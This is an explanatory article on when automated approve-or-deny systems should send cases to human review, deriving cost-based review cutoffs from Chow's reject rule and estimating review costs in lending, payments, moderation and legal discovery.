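# Pricing human review as a decision option in automated approve-or-deny systems

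## Approving, denying or asking a person: the basic setting

An approve-or-deny system is software that decides requests one by one, such as whether to grant a loan, let a payment through or leave a post up. Many of these systems can also pass a request to a person, who then decides it. This step is called review, escalation or deferral. A review takes staff time, so it has a price, which a firm can weigh against the expected cost of letting the software decide on its own. The question comes up in fraud checks, content moderation, medical authorization and the work of coding agents, which are AI programs that write software and run commands on a computer.

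### A lender with 10,000 requests a day

A hypothetical online lender makes loans of about $1,000 and receives 10,000 applications a day. A statistical model turns each applicant's form and credit record into a score. The software then pays out the loan, sends a refusal, or puts the file in a queue for a loan officer. A review is valuable largely because the officer can do things the software can't, such as phoning an employer or asking for a payslip.

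The simplest way to sort the applications is with two cutoffs on the score. The software decides alone when the score is below the lower cutoff or above the upper one, and sends everything in between to a person. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) describes this arrangement for yes-or-no decisions in general.

Real payment systems are similar. Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, sells a fraud screen called Radar. According to Stripe's *Radar Rules*, a business has the same three choices and can block, review or allow a payment. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* shows a payment with a risk score of 68, which Radar rates as elevated risk and puts in the business's manual review queue, although the card network has already approved the charge. So review can follow a provisional approval, whereas the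 lender's applicant gets no money until the officer has finished the review. According to Stripe's *Review payments*, however, businesses can't manually review ACH or SEPA direct debits, which pull money straight from bank accounts in the United States and Europe. Stripe advises writing a rule that allows or blocks them instead.

A fraud score of 68 may only mean that the payment looks worse than one with a score of 60. It is not a 68 percent chance of fraud. To weigh costs, the lender needs the probability p that a request ought to be denied, given the information the system has. For a loan, "ought to be denied" means that the borrower would not pay it back. An application with p = 0.04 should belong to a group in which about 4 borrowers in 100 default.

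A stated probability is reliable only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the outcome occurs. In Muric and Minton's example, if the software gives cases a probability of 0.95, then 95 percent of them should turn out to belong to the class in question. Likewise, of 1,000 loans made at a default probability of p = 0.04, about 40 should default. If 80 do, the true risk is twice the stated one, and every later calculation that uses p will contain the error. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the classic rule for handing over doubtful cases no longer gives the best trade-off once the probabilities contain errors. Muric and Minton assume perfect calibration, which simplifies their mathematics but is hard for a real lender to achieve, because it never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

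*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity and novelty as two reasons for software to withhold a decision. In ambiguous cases, some borrowers who repay and some who default look the same on paper, and more records of the same sort won't help distinguish them. A novel request resembles nothing in the model's training data, perhaps because the world has changed or because somebody has built the request to fool the model. A middling p is a decent sign of ambiguity, but p can fail to reveal novelty because a model may produce a value close to 0 or 1 for an application unlike any it was trained on.

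### What each mistake costs, and to whom

The software can make two kinds of error. A false approval grants a request that should have been denied, which causes a loss of A. Say the lender loses $400 on a bad loan, net of anything it recovers. A wrong denial turns away someone who would have repaid, and it costs the lender D, perhaps $100 in forgone interest and fees.

The expected cost is the loss multiplied by its probability. For an application with p = 0.3, approving costs 0.3 × $400 = $120 on average and denying costs 0.7 × $100 = $70, so a lender with only those two options would deny it.

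These figures count only the lender's losses. A refused applicant goes without the loan or borrows elsewhere at a higher cost, and the lender's accounts don't show that loss. If the lender or a regulator valued it at $150 and counted it, D would be $250, denying would cost $175 on average, and the same application should be approved. Repayment data can't settle this, because it is a judgement about whose losses to count. Losses fall differently in card payments, where the shop often bears the loss from a fraudulent charge and an honest customer whose card is declined has to find another way to pay.

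A and D also vary from one request to the next, since a bad loan of $5,000 costs more than one of $200. One sample rule in Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* sends every prepaid-card payment above $1,000 to review, so review depends on the size of the possible loss as well as the chance of fraud. For the imaginary lender, fixed values of $400 and $100 are enough throughout.

The review cost, c, is the direct cost of one review. If an officer spends 12 minutes on a file, and an hour of the officer's time costs the lender $50 with overheads, then c is $10. The deferral rate is the share of cases that go to review, and coverage is the share that the software decides alone. If the lender reviews 500 of its 10,000 daily cases, the deferral rate is 5 percent and coverage is 95 percent. Even at that rate, the reviews take 100 hours a day, which is work for about fourteen officers.

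### Why a review is never free

Hendrickx and colleagues point out that software which abstains when it is likely to err, and asks a person instead, can do better on the cases it keeps, that users may trust it more, and that people still have to step in for only a small number of cases. These benefits make it easy to assume that the software should ask whenever it is unsure, since the worst outcome would be a few minutes of someone's time wasted.

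Taken literally, an instruction to "escalate when in doubt" would send almost every application to an officer, because almost every one has some chance of going bad. If reviews were free and officers never erred, the lender would do best to review all 10,000 applications. In practice, that would take 2,000 hours of reading and cost $100,000 a day, and no lender operates this way. The instruction leaves open how much doubt justifies a review, which depends on what the review costs.

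And $10 is only part of what it costs. Suppose that 1 in 20 creditworthy applicants gets tired of waiting and borrows elsewhere, which loses the lender the same $100 as a wrong denial. Suppose also that the officer's catch rate, the share of bad applications that the officer does deny, is 80 percent. (To be generous, say the officer never turns down a good applicant.) For 100 applications at each of two levels of p, the average costs come out like this:

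| What the lender does with 100 applications | p = 0.04 | p = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve them all | $1,600 | $8,000 |
| Deny them all | $9,600 | $8,000 |
| Review them all, counting only the officer's time | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Review them all, also counting lost applicants and missed bad loans | $1,800 | $3,000 |

At p = 0.04, a batch of 100 applications has 4 bad ones and 96 good ones. Approving them all costs 4 × $400 = $1,600. Reviewing them all takes $1,000 of the officer's time. On average, 4.8 good applicants also leave during the wait, which costs $480, and the officer approves 0.8 bad loans, which costs $320. Review therefore costs $1,800, or $200 more than approving everyone, even though the software had some doubt about these applicants.

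The same officer, with the same delays and mistakes, is well worth using at p = 0.20. The batch then contains 20 bad applications. The officer misses 4 of them and 4 good applicants withdraw, but the lender still comes out $5,000 ahead of either automatic decision. This holds even though reviewer mistakes alone cost $16 per application, more than the officer's time does.

These percentages are assumptions, and a lender with faster or more accurate officers might find that review is worth the money at p = 0.04. Leaving the percentages out amounts to assuming that they are zero. Muric and Minton come close to this by giving every review a cost of one unit and assuming the reviewer is perfect. That is a fair simplification for studying where the cutoffs should go, but a firm that used it to calculate its own costs would tend to review too much.

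The lender's officers can review only 500 applications a day, so time spent on one application is unavailable for another. By the figures above, an officer who spends an hour on five applications at p = 0.04 loses the lender $10, while an hour on five applications at p = 0.20 saves it $250. On a quiet day this hardly matters, because the officer can review both groups. When more than 500 applications warrant review in a day, each needless escalation takes the place of a useful one, and the applicant who misses out either waits until the next day or gets the decision the software would have made alone.

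The full price of a review therefore includes the direct cost c, the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes, the cost of the wait, and the value of the other reviews it displaces. Only c is likely to appear on an invoice. The other parts vary with the case, the officer and the length of the queue, so they are harder to estimate and easy to leave out.

### Where the idea comes from

Assigning a loss to not deciding goes back to machines that read bank checks. In 1957, C. K. Chow, at the Burroughs Corporation, was working on the recognition of printed characters, where poor printing could leave a numeral ambiguous. Chow let the machine reject such a character instead of guessing, and gave every outcome a loss, possibly in dollars. The loss for a rejection was greater than for a correct reading and smaller than for a misreading. Losses could also differ between misreadings, since taking a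 four for an asterisk may do less harm than taking it for a nine. In a second paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow, by then at IBM, sent rejects to a rescan or manual inspection, and noted that rejecting also throws out some characters the machine would have read correctly. Both papers are reprinted in Ashok Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). This approach was first known as the reject option. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the term selective classification and studied the trade-off between coverage, the share of cases the software answers, and the error rate on those cases. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, also considered the person who receives the rejected case, and called their approach learning to defer. Their software takes account of the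 reviewer's weaknesses, and may keep a case it is unsure about if the reviewer would probably do worse. Research on this continues, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) came out in November.

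## The decision rule when a review has a fixed price

The lender's table compared approval, denial and review at only two values of p. If every review costs the same and the reviewer is always right, we can derive a rule for every value of p with a few lines of algebra. An online shop is a clearer example than the lender because the costs of its two mistakes differ more. Suppose a fraudulent card payment costs the shop $500 in lost goods (A = $500), and turning away an honest customer costs it $50 in lost profit (D = $50).

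### Where the two cutoffs come from

If a payment has probability p of being fraudulent, approving it costs pA on average and denying it costs (1 − p)D. A review costs c either way. The shop should choose whichever of the three is cheapest.

Review is better than approval when c < pA, or p > c/A. It is better than denial when c < (1 − p)D, or p < 1 − c/D. Review is therefore the best choice when p is between c/A and 1 − c/D, which is the review band. The software should approve payments with p below the band and deny payments with p above it.

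At c = $10, the band runs from 10/500 = 0.02 to 1 − 10/50 = 0.80. A payment with p = 0.30 would cost $150 on average to approve and $35 to deny, so a $10 review is cheaper than either. At p = 0.01 approval costs only $5 on average, and at p = 0.90 denial costs only $5, so in both cases the shop saves money by skipping the review.

| Cost of one review | Approve automatically below | Deny automatically above | Width of the band |
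|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| $10 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| $25 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| $45.45 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

The band closes when c/A equals 1 − c/D, which happens at c = AD/(A + D). For the shop, that is 25,000/550, or about $45.45, and the two cutoffs are then both p = D/(A + D), or about 0.09. Approving and denying cost the same at this p, so a shop without reviewers would switch from approving to denying there. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (2026) uses the same switching point as its benchmark for software that decides every case alone.

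The switching point is also where the software's better option costs the most, at $45.45. For any other payment, either approving or denying costs less, so a review that is too expensive at the switching point is too expensive everywhere. At $50 a case, review isn't worth buying even if the reviewer never makes a mistake.

### Why the band is lopsided

When both mistakes cost the same, the review band is in the middle of the scale, around p = 0.5. Muric and Minton show that if the aim is to get as many decisions right as possible, a review is worth the smaller of p and 1 − p, so the best cases to review are those closest to 0.5.

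At $10 a review, the shop's band is asymmetric, reaching 0.07 below the switching point and 0.71 above it. A fraudulent payment costs $500, so a 2 percent chance of one justifies a $10 review. A wrong denial costs only $50, so the chance of one has to reach 20 percent to justify the same review.

Because of the same difference, the range of payments sent to review shrinks mostly from the top when reviews get more expensive. Each extra dollar raises the lower cutoff by 1/500 and reduces the upper one by 1/50, which is ten times as much. If c rises from $10 to $25, the shop starts to automatically deny all payments with a fraud probability between 0.50 and 0.80, although between 20 and 50 percent of the customers making them are honest.

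When a review costs $30, the software should send a payment to a person if the probability of fraud, p, is between 0.06 and 0.40. It should therefore deny a payment at p = 0.5 without review, even though that is the most uncertain case, and send a payment at p = 0.10 to a person, even though that payment is 90 percent likely to be honest. A rule that sends only the most uncertain payments to review would get both cases wrong.

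*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) works through a similar case on the Columbia River, where water above 18°C can harm salmon. In its main scenario, missing a dangerously warm day costs as much as 100 expert reviews, and a false alarm costs as much as three. If the reviewer is always right, a prediction that the day is safe should go to review when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1 percent, and a prediction of danger should go when that chance exceeds 33 percent. The paper describes these costs as illustrative, but few people would arrive at such different cutoffs by intuition.

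### A $20 payment and a $20,000 payment

A shop may receive one payment of $20 and another of $20,000. Suppose approving a fraudulent payment loses the shop the whole amount, denying a legitimate one loses it a 10 percent profit margin, and a review still costs $10.

For the $20 payment, A is $20 and D is $2, so the band closes when the price of a review reaches $1.82. A $10 review is therefore not worthwhile at any value of p, and the software should approve when p is below 0.09 and deny when it is above. For the $20,000 payment, A is $20,000 and D is $2,000, so the band runs from 0.0005 to 0.995 and nearly every such payment should be reviewed. Under these assumptions, a $10 review can be worthwhile only for payments above $110.

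The upper cutoff moves less if D, the cost of a wrong denial, doesn't grow with the payment. With D fixed at $50, the shop should still deny the $20,000 payment automatically once p passes 0.80.

A single pair of cutoffs for all payments would therefore waste reviews on small amounts and skip them on large ones. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) likewise states that, in software that reads financial documents, one confidence threshold is generally not optimal for fields whose errors have different consequences.

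### Chow's rule and Yao's three-way decisions

If the two mistakes cost the same, the band runs from c/A to 1 − c/A and closes when a review costs half as much as an error. This is Chow's rule, from the 1970 paper. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) point out in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that the 1970 rule treats all errors alike, unlike the 1957 paper. In *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*, Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) interpret c/A as the highest chance of error that the user will tolerate. If an error costs $100 and a review costs $10, the software should decide alone only when it is at least 90 percent sure.

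Chow proved that no other rule makes fewer errors while sending the same share of cases to review. Any other rule must automatically decide some case that has a higher chance of error than one it sends to review, and swapping the two would reduce the expected number of errors.

He also showed how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rate alone. Suppose lowering the tolerated chance of error from 11 to 10 percent sends another 200 cases to review. Each of them had a chance of error between 10 and 11 percent, so the change avoids about 21 errors. Adding up such steps gives the whole error rate without checking any answers, as long as the probabilities are exact.

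*Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) gives an upper limit on the share of cases that Chow's rule can send to review. If software would err on 3 percent of cases when deciding all of them, and it sends a case to review when the chance of error is above 10 percent, it can send at most 3/10, or 30 percent, of cases to review. A larger share would contain more errors than the software would make across all cases.

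Yiyu Yao, a computer scientist at the University of Regina, reached the same cutoffs from rough set theory, which sorts objects into those that belong to a category, those that don't, and a boundary region that the available description can't settle. In *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)*, Yao interprets these regions as acceptance, rejection and a deferred decision, and derives the two thresholds between them, alpha and beta, from the costs.

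The translation uses the probability that a payment is honest, 1 − p. The system accepts the payment if this probability is at least alpha, rejects it if it is at most beta, and defers in between. If correct decisions cost nothing and a deferral costs c, then alpha is 1 − c/A and beta is c/D. For the shop, where a review costs $10, alpha is 0.98 and beta is 0.20, or p = 0.02 and p = 0.80. *Three-way Investment Decisions with Decision-theoretic Rough Sets* (Liu, Yao and Li, 2011) applies the method to choosing investments, with profits in place of losses.

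### What the rule takes for granted

The rule requires estimates of A, D and c, and even c is harder to estimate than it seems. But each cutoff depends on only one of the two error costs. If a fraud costs the shop $250 instead of the estimated $500, the lower cutoff for a $10 review should be 0.04 instead of 0.02, while the upper cutoff stays at 0.80.

Pricing a review is harder when the harm from a mistake and the effort of a review have no common unit, for instance when a mistake injures a patient and a review takes an hour of a doctor's time. Franc and colleagues study two ways to avoid setting a price. One limits the average loss from automatic decisions, and the other sets a minimum for coverage. They prove that both lead to the same kind of rule as an explicit price, which is to send a case to review when its expected loss exceeds some cutoff. But the cutoff still implies a price. If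 the shop starts reviewing at p = 0.05, it is acting as if a review cost 0.05 × $500 = $25.

The rule also assumes that losses can simply be added together. It treats a hundred losses of $500 like one loss of $50,000, which is wrong for a shop that the larger loss would bankrupt. It treats each payment separately, although a fraudster who gets one payment through will probably try another. Some performance measures also can't be calculated by adding up a score for each payment. One is F1, a common ratio that combines missed frauds and false alarms. As Muric and Minton note, the cutoff that maximizes F1 is half the F1 score it achieves, so the right decision on one payment depends on how the software does on all the others.

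The cost of a review can also depend on whether the payment is fraudulent. Suppose a review costs $10 for a fraudulent payment and $15 for an honest one, because some honest customers give up waiting. *Support Vector Machines with a Reject Option* (Grandvalet, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues, 2008) gives formulas for this case, and with these figures the band shrinks from 0.02–0.80 to about 0.03–0.78. Reviewer mistakes narrow it further, and a cap on daily reviews can leave some payments in the band unreviewed.

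Finally, p has to be accurate near the cutoffs. Errors elsewhere may be harmless. At $10 a review, for example, a payment rated 0.30 goes to a person, which is still the right decision if its true p is 0.50. But the shop must be able to tell p = 0.01 from p = 0.03, a difference of only 10 versus 30 frauds per thousand payments. This is hard to learn from a small data set, which is one reason to consider including the option of review in training.

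### Training the software to hand cases over

Bartlett and Wegkamp keep a single score but change how the software learns it. They modify the support vector machine, a standard classifier whose training penalizes an error in proportion to how far the score lies on the wrong side of zero. They make this penalty steeper when reviews are cheap. If a review costs a tenth as much as an error, the penalty is nine times as steep as in the standard version, which discourages confident mistakes. Cases with scores near zero go to review. They prove that the best possible score under this penalty reproduces Chow's rule.

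Grandvalet and colleagues extended the method to unequal error costs. They tested it on four medical data sets, with equal error costs and a review costing 0.45 times as much as an error. It showed no statistically significant improvement over an ordinary support vector machine with a review range added afterwards. They note that equal error costs favor the simpler method, since it then has only one cutoff to find.

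In *Learning with Rejection*, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016) train two functions together, a classifier and a separate rejector that picks the cases to hand over. This can help when the classifier is too simple for its task. For example, a fraud model might only be able to add up points for each feature of an order. Gift-card orders placed at night might be fraudulent half the time, yet get the same low score as thousands of safe orders. No cutoff on that score can separate the two groups, but a rejector that combines the features differently could learn to send the night-time gift-card orders to a person.

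Experiments on seven data sets compared joint training with a version of Bartlett and Wegkamp's method. With a review priced at a quarter of an error, joint training had the lower average cost on six data sets, and the difference was statistically significant on five. On a data set of skin images, it reduced the cost from 0.158 to 0.043. But on a data set of liver disorders, it sent 98 percent of cases to review and cost 0.248, when sending all of them would have cost 0.25. The baseline was a cutoff on a support vector machine's score, so the results don't show that joint training beats a flexible model with calibrated probabilities.

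Theory suggests that a developer can often train the classifier first and decide which cases to send to review afterwards. According to *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection* (2023), if the family of classifiers under consideration includes the best possible one, that classifier remains the best whatever rejector (the rule that sends cases to review) is used with it.

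*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that doesn't estimate p. The rule depends only on which side of each cutoff p is on, so the method trains a classifier for each cutoff. For the shop, one classifier would separate payments with p above 0.02 from those below it, and the other would do the same at 0.80. A payment above the lower cutoff but not the upper one goes to review. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels, one version of the method beat its rivals, including one based on estimated probabilities, in most tests. It may therefore suit a shop whose past fraud labels are unreliable.

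On Yu and colleagues' Columbia River data, Chow's confidence rule had the lowest cost, equivalent to 0.416 reviews per day. Reviewing every day with a perfect expert would cost 1.0. A separately trained estimate of the software's errors cost 0.567, although it was slightly better at ranking days by their risk of error. Its 1 percent cutoff had to be set from 1,195 days of data, only about 98 of which contained errors. Two learned deferral methods cost 1.048 and 1.310, more than reviewing every day, but they trained only the rejector, not the classifier, so they don't fully test joint training. Across 12 other classifiers, the separately trained estimate had no clear advantage over the confidence rule, beating it on six.

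Cutoffs on a calibrated probability are also easier to change. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that a new rejection cost usually requires retraining the rejector. If the shop's price per review rises from $10 to $25, a developer who trusts p only has to change the cutoffs from 0.02 and 0.80 to 0.05 and 0.50.

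## Estimating what a review costs

The lender's $10 review cost was 12 minutes of an officer's time at $50 an hour. Suppose the online shop calculated its own $10 the same way. Many estimates include only the reviewer's time, although a review has other costs that a firm can measure. The decision rule also requires A and D, the costs of a false approval and a wrong denial, which are usually harder to estimate than the cost of a reviewer's time.

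### Minutes, wages and what they leave out

The hourly figure should be a loaded wage, meaning pay plus benefits, software, office space and supervision. Time-driven activity-based costing, a method from health care, needs only the length of a task and the cost of a minute of staff capacity. In the study plan in *A Value-Based Comparison of the Management of Ambulatory Respiratory Diseases*, observers time each step of a patient's care. The researchers calculate the cost per minute by dividing a year's spending on staff, equipment and overheads by the minutes that staff spent caring for patients that year.

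Asking staff to log their time is cheaper than sending observers, but staff forget to record some of it. *Practice characteristics and prior authorization costs* (2014) used such logs in nine primary care practices in central New York to measure the work of getting insurers' permission for treatments. Six practices thought they had recorded over 90 percent of the work. The other three guessed 50 to 70 percent, largely because some staff didn't report consistently. For those three, dividing the logged hours by the true number of requests would understate the cost per request by 30 to 50 percent.

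*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) reports the cost of human content moderation. The researchers work at Zefr, which checks whether online videos are suitable to appear beside advertisements. Professional reviewers labeled 1,500 videos for $974, or about 65 cents each, watching at most the first minute of each. The researchers calculated this cost by multiplying review time by an hourly rate. Their formula has no separate term for training or for the senior colleague who rechecked a sample of the labels.

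Training and rechecking are easy to add to the estimate. Two weeks of training at $50 an hour costs the shop $4,000. That comes to 45 cents a review if the reviewer stays for a year and handles 8,800 payments, but $1.82 if the reviewer leaves after three months. Having a second person recheck one case in ten adds another dollar per review.

Delay is harder to measure. Some honest customers cancel while they wait, and more will do so if the queue gets longer. The shop can better estimate this loss by holding a random selection of low-risk payments for the usual review time and counting the extra cancellations. Comparing cancellations among reviewed and unreviewed customers is less reliable, because the reviewed ones were unusual to begin with. The random test still misses customers who complete the purchase but never return. Finding them would take a churn study, which follows customers for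 months to see who leaves.

A review costs more when it interrupts the reviewer's other work. A developer might need one minute to approve a coding agent's command and another nine to get back into what they were doing. At $100 an hour, the approval costs $1.67 and the recovery time costs $15, but a log of review time would include only the first minute. The firm could estimate the rest by comparing how long similar tasks take with and without such requests.

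Finally, the cost of review includes handling appeals against reviewers' denials. The cost of appeals against automatic denials belongs in D, and a firm that counts the cost of all appeals as part of review will make review look too expensive.

The table adds up these costs for a payment with p = 0.03, using invented but plausible figures.

| Part of the price | How the shop estimates it | Cost per review |
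|---|---|---|
| Reading and deciding | 12 minutes at $50 an hour | $10.00 |
| Rechecking | One case in ten, at $10 each | $1.00 |
| Training | $4,000 spread over 8,800 reviews | $0.45 |
| Appeals | One case in twenty, at $10 each | $0.50 |
| Honest customers who cancel | 5 percent of them, at $50 each | $2.43 |
| Total | | $14.38 |

With these additions, the review band shrinks from 0.02–0.80 to about 0.029–0.75, even if the reviewer never makes a mistake.

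### What published figures count

Published figures often cover more or less than one review. American banks, for example, must report suspicious transactions to the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which estimates that a report takes 1.98 hours. A survey of banks found that it takes 21.41 hours, according to SIFMA's *Joint Trades to FinCEN*, a summary of a letter from financial trade groups. At $50 an hour, a report would cost $99 by FinCEN's estimate and about $1,070 by the survey's.

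Much of the gap probably comes from what each figure includes. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* explains that the 1.98 hours cover producing, checking and filing the report, but not running the monitoring software, reviewing its alerts or turning alerts into cases. ABA Banking Journal (2020) reported that FinCEN had proposed counting the time banks spend on case reviews, including cases that never lead to a report. The trade groups also have an interest in a high figure.

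Neither number is the price of reviewing one alert. If a bank reviews ten alerts for every report it files and spends 20 hours on those ten alerts, each takes two hours on average. The bank would still have to pay for its monitoring software if it reviewed one fewer alert.

A similar dispute concerns requests to search bank records for a named person. FinCEN estimates that each name takes three and a half minutes on average, but ICBA argues on behalf of community banks in its *Letter to FinCEN on Its Estimated Time for Information Collection* (2025) that the burden is far greater.

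In medicine, some of the best-known figures measure costs to providers rather than insurers. CAQH, an organization that tracks administrative costs in American health care, estimates that a transaction handled manually costs a medical provider about $8 on average, across many kinds of paperwork including claims (CAQH, 2025). It also estimates that a provider saves 15 minutes by submitting a prior authorization, the request for an insurer's permission, in a standard electronic format instead of by fax, email or mail (CAQH, 2026). An insurer that counts only its own nurses' and doctors' time misses any work its reviews create for the provider. The price of a review should include that extra work, such as finding another test result for the reviewer, but not the work of sending the original request, which the provider would have had to do anyway.

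### The average review and one more review

All these figures are averages, but the decision about a single payment depends on marginal cost, what one more review would add. Suppose the shop pays $400 a day for a reviewer who can do 40 reviews in that time. On a quiet day with 20 reviews, wages average $20 per review. A 21st review adds nothing to the wage bill, because the shop is paying the reviewer anyway.

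On a busy day the average cost per review falls to $10, but a 41st review would leave another payment unreviewed. If reviewing that payment would have prevented $60 in expected losses, the 41st review costs $60. An extra review costs least on quiet days, when the average is highest.

A shop that always uses the average cost per review will review too little on quiet days. If cancellations and other extras come to $3 a review and the reviewer has time to spare, the review band should run from 0.006 to 0.94. The wage matters again when the shop decides whether to hire: a second reviewer at $400 a day is worth hiring if the additional reviews would save more than that in total. If the shop pays an outside firm per case, the marginal cost is the contract price. If the contract has a minimum volume, reviews below that minimum add no cost.

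Fraud teams may be having more busy days. In the survey for Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), 52 percent of fraud professionals at merchants said they had been spending more time on fraud prevention over the past year. Among the senior ones, 52 percent expected spending on fraud staff to stay flat or fall over the next two years.

### What lawyers said a mistake would cost

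Document review in United States lawsuits is an example in which both reviews and errors have prices. Each side must hand over documents relevant to the other's request, but may withhold privileged ones, such as confidential messages to a lawyer, if it lists them in a log. *Jointly Minimizing the Expected Costs of Review for Responsiveness and Privilege* (Oard, Sebastiani and Vinjumur, 2018) describes MINECORE, a system for making these decisions. Software first estimates how likely each document is to be relevant and how likely it is to be privileged. A junior lawyer checks a document's relevance if the expected saving exceeds the price of the check. A senior lawyer then checks for privilege by the same rule.

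The researchers asked two lawyers and a technical expert to think of a real case and put a price on each outcome. All three priced a junior review at $1 and a senior review at $5. The prices they put on errors differed widely, perhaps because they had different cases in mind.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing a privileged document | $600 | $100 | $1,000 |
| Logging a document as privileged when it isn't | $150 | $10 | $1 |
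| Withholding a relevant document as irrelevant | $15 | $8 | $1 |
| Median total cost, software alone | $94,000 | $24,000 | $10,000 |
| Median total cost, MINECORE | $73,000 | $24,000 | $10,000 |
| Median total cost, lawyers alone | $248,000 | $248,000 | $248,000 |

The totals come from a simulation on 199,328 Reuters news stories, because no public collection had labels for both relevance and privilege. Each of 120 pairs of news topics stood in for relevance and privilege, and the simulated lawyers never made mistakes. The table is therefore better evidence of the effect of prices than of what a law firm would save. With the first expert's prices, MINECORE beat software alone on all 120 pairs and never sent more than 10 percent of documents to junior lawyers or 4 percent to senior ones. With the second expert's prices, software alone cost only about 2 percent more than MINECORE.

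The third expert assigned the highest cost to disclosing a privileged document, yet MINECORE selected no documents for review. Withholding any document costs at most $1 in this case, so even a $1 review can't save more than it costs. A high value of A doesn't justify review if the opposite mistake costs almost nothing.

At these prices, the software should hand over a relevant document only if the chance it is privileged is below about 1 in 1,000. The $10,000 total suggests about 10,000 mistakes at $1 each, in a collection with 6,000 to 14,000 relevant documents. So the software probably withheld nearly everything the other side was entitled to see. A court probably wouldn't treat that as 10,000 separate one-dollar errors. Oard and colleagues acknowledge that courts may forgive a few errors but penalize many heavily, which a fixed price per error can't represent.

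Oard, Vinjumur and Sebastiani show in *When is it Rational to Review for Privilege?* how such prices might be derived. In their example, disclosing one privileged document has a 2 percent chance of forcing a $100,000 settlement, so A is $2,000. Wrongly withholding documents costs nothing until the excess reaches 4 percent of the number that are privileged. The other side then challenges the whole review and again gets $100,000. If 500 documents are privileged, this happens after 20 mistakes, so each costs $5,000 on average. If the challenge came at 3 percent instead, the average would be about $6,700. These averages spread the loss evenly over the mistakes, but at the 4 percent threshold the whole $100,000 is lost on the 20th.

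### A content moderation firm prices its errors

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the Zefr researchers, compares the cost of a review with the cost of a moderation error. A language model decides whether a text or video falls into a category such as hate or violence, and a much simpler model estimates the probability that this answer is right. The simpler model uses the language model's stated confidence, the probabilities it gave to its possible answers, and whether it marked the evidence or the rule as inconclusive. If the estimate is below a threshold, the case goes to a person.

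The researchers again priced reviews as time multiplied by an hourly rate. They priced errors by projecting how much business the firm would lose when customers left over uncaught mistakes. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error. They then tried thresholds from 0.35 to 0.70 on data they had set aside and chose the one with the lowest total cost, which was consistently near 0.5.

The tests covered texts with up to seven language models and videos with nine, and compared the method with simpler rules based only on the language model's own probabilities. For GPT-4o mini on texts, the method cut the reported cost from $132 under the best simpler rule to $38, and reviews from 331 to 148. For the same model on videos, the cost fell from $37 to $22 and reviews from 107 to 80. The method saved nothing on videos for the Qwen and Llama models.

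These dollar savings are overstated. Each text test contained 150 errors, and trusting the language model every time cost $127, or about 85 cents an error. A review should then cost about 54 cents, so the 148 reviews alone come to $80, more than twice the reported total. The cost formula is wrong because it subtracts the cost of each error a reviewer catches, although it never added that cost.

The reported figures imply that reviewers caught about 100 of the 150 errors. The remaining 50 cost $42, which brings the corrected total to about $123, only $4 less than having no reviewers. The same correction raises the total for the best simpler rule to about $219. The second model is therefore much better than that rule at choosing cases for review, but it saves almost nothing compared with full automation.

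This is because the ratio is 0.64. Both kinds of error cost the same here, so under Chow's rule no case is worth reviewing once the ratio reaches 0.5, even if the reviewer is perfect. If the second model estimates that a "yes" is 70 percent likely to be wrong, changing the answer to "no" costs less than asking a person. So either this firm shouldn't buy reviews, or its errors cost more than 85 cents.

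The second explanation is plausible, because a single advertisement beside a violent video might lose a client, while most errors go unnoticed. Bachar and colleagues note that real costs vary with the severity of the error, which their fixed price doesn't reflect. They also report that changing the ratio doesn't affect which methods do best, but their sensitivity table is hard to reconcile with their formula. For GPT-4o mini on texts, the relative cost falls from 78 to 38 when the ratio rises from 0.4 to 0.64, then climbs to 178 at 0.9, yet making reviews more expensive can't reduce the total if the same cases go to review.

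### Working backwards from existing cutoffs

A firm that has never priced a review may already have cutoffs, and each implies a price. Starting reviews at p = 0.05, as in the earlier example, implies a price of $25 for the shop. If the shop also denies automatically above p = 0.80, that cutoff implies a price of 0.20 × $50 = $10. Both prices can't be right, and if the true price is $10, the lower cutoff makes sense only if a fraud costs $200. Comparing the implied prices is a quick way to find inconsistencies, and it gives managers something specific to discuss.

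However, this calculation can't establish the right price. Somebody may have chosen 0.05 because it kept three reviewers busy, or copied it from a vendor's default settings. If the shop puts the implied $25 back into the rule, it will get 0.05 again, whatever a review really costs.

An implied price also depends on how accurate the probabilities are. The 0.5 threshold in the Zefr study implies that a review costs half as much as an error, although the stated ratio was 0.64. This calculation assumes that a score of 0.5 means a 50 percent chance of being right. It may not, because the researchers had removed many of the language model's correct answers from the training data, which can make errors look more common than they are.

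### Which estimates need the most care

Because the lower cutoff is c/A, doubling the estimate of c changes it as much as halving the estimate of A. In practice, A is often less certain. Suppose the shop is confident that a review costs between $8 and $14, but knows only that a fraud costs between $250 and $1,000. The uncertainty about c puts the cutoff between 0.016 and 0.028, while the uncertainty about A puts it between 0.01 and 0.04. The shop would learn less from timing its reviewers more precisely than from finding out what happens after a fraud, including how often it recovers the goods and what fees it pays.

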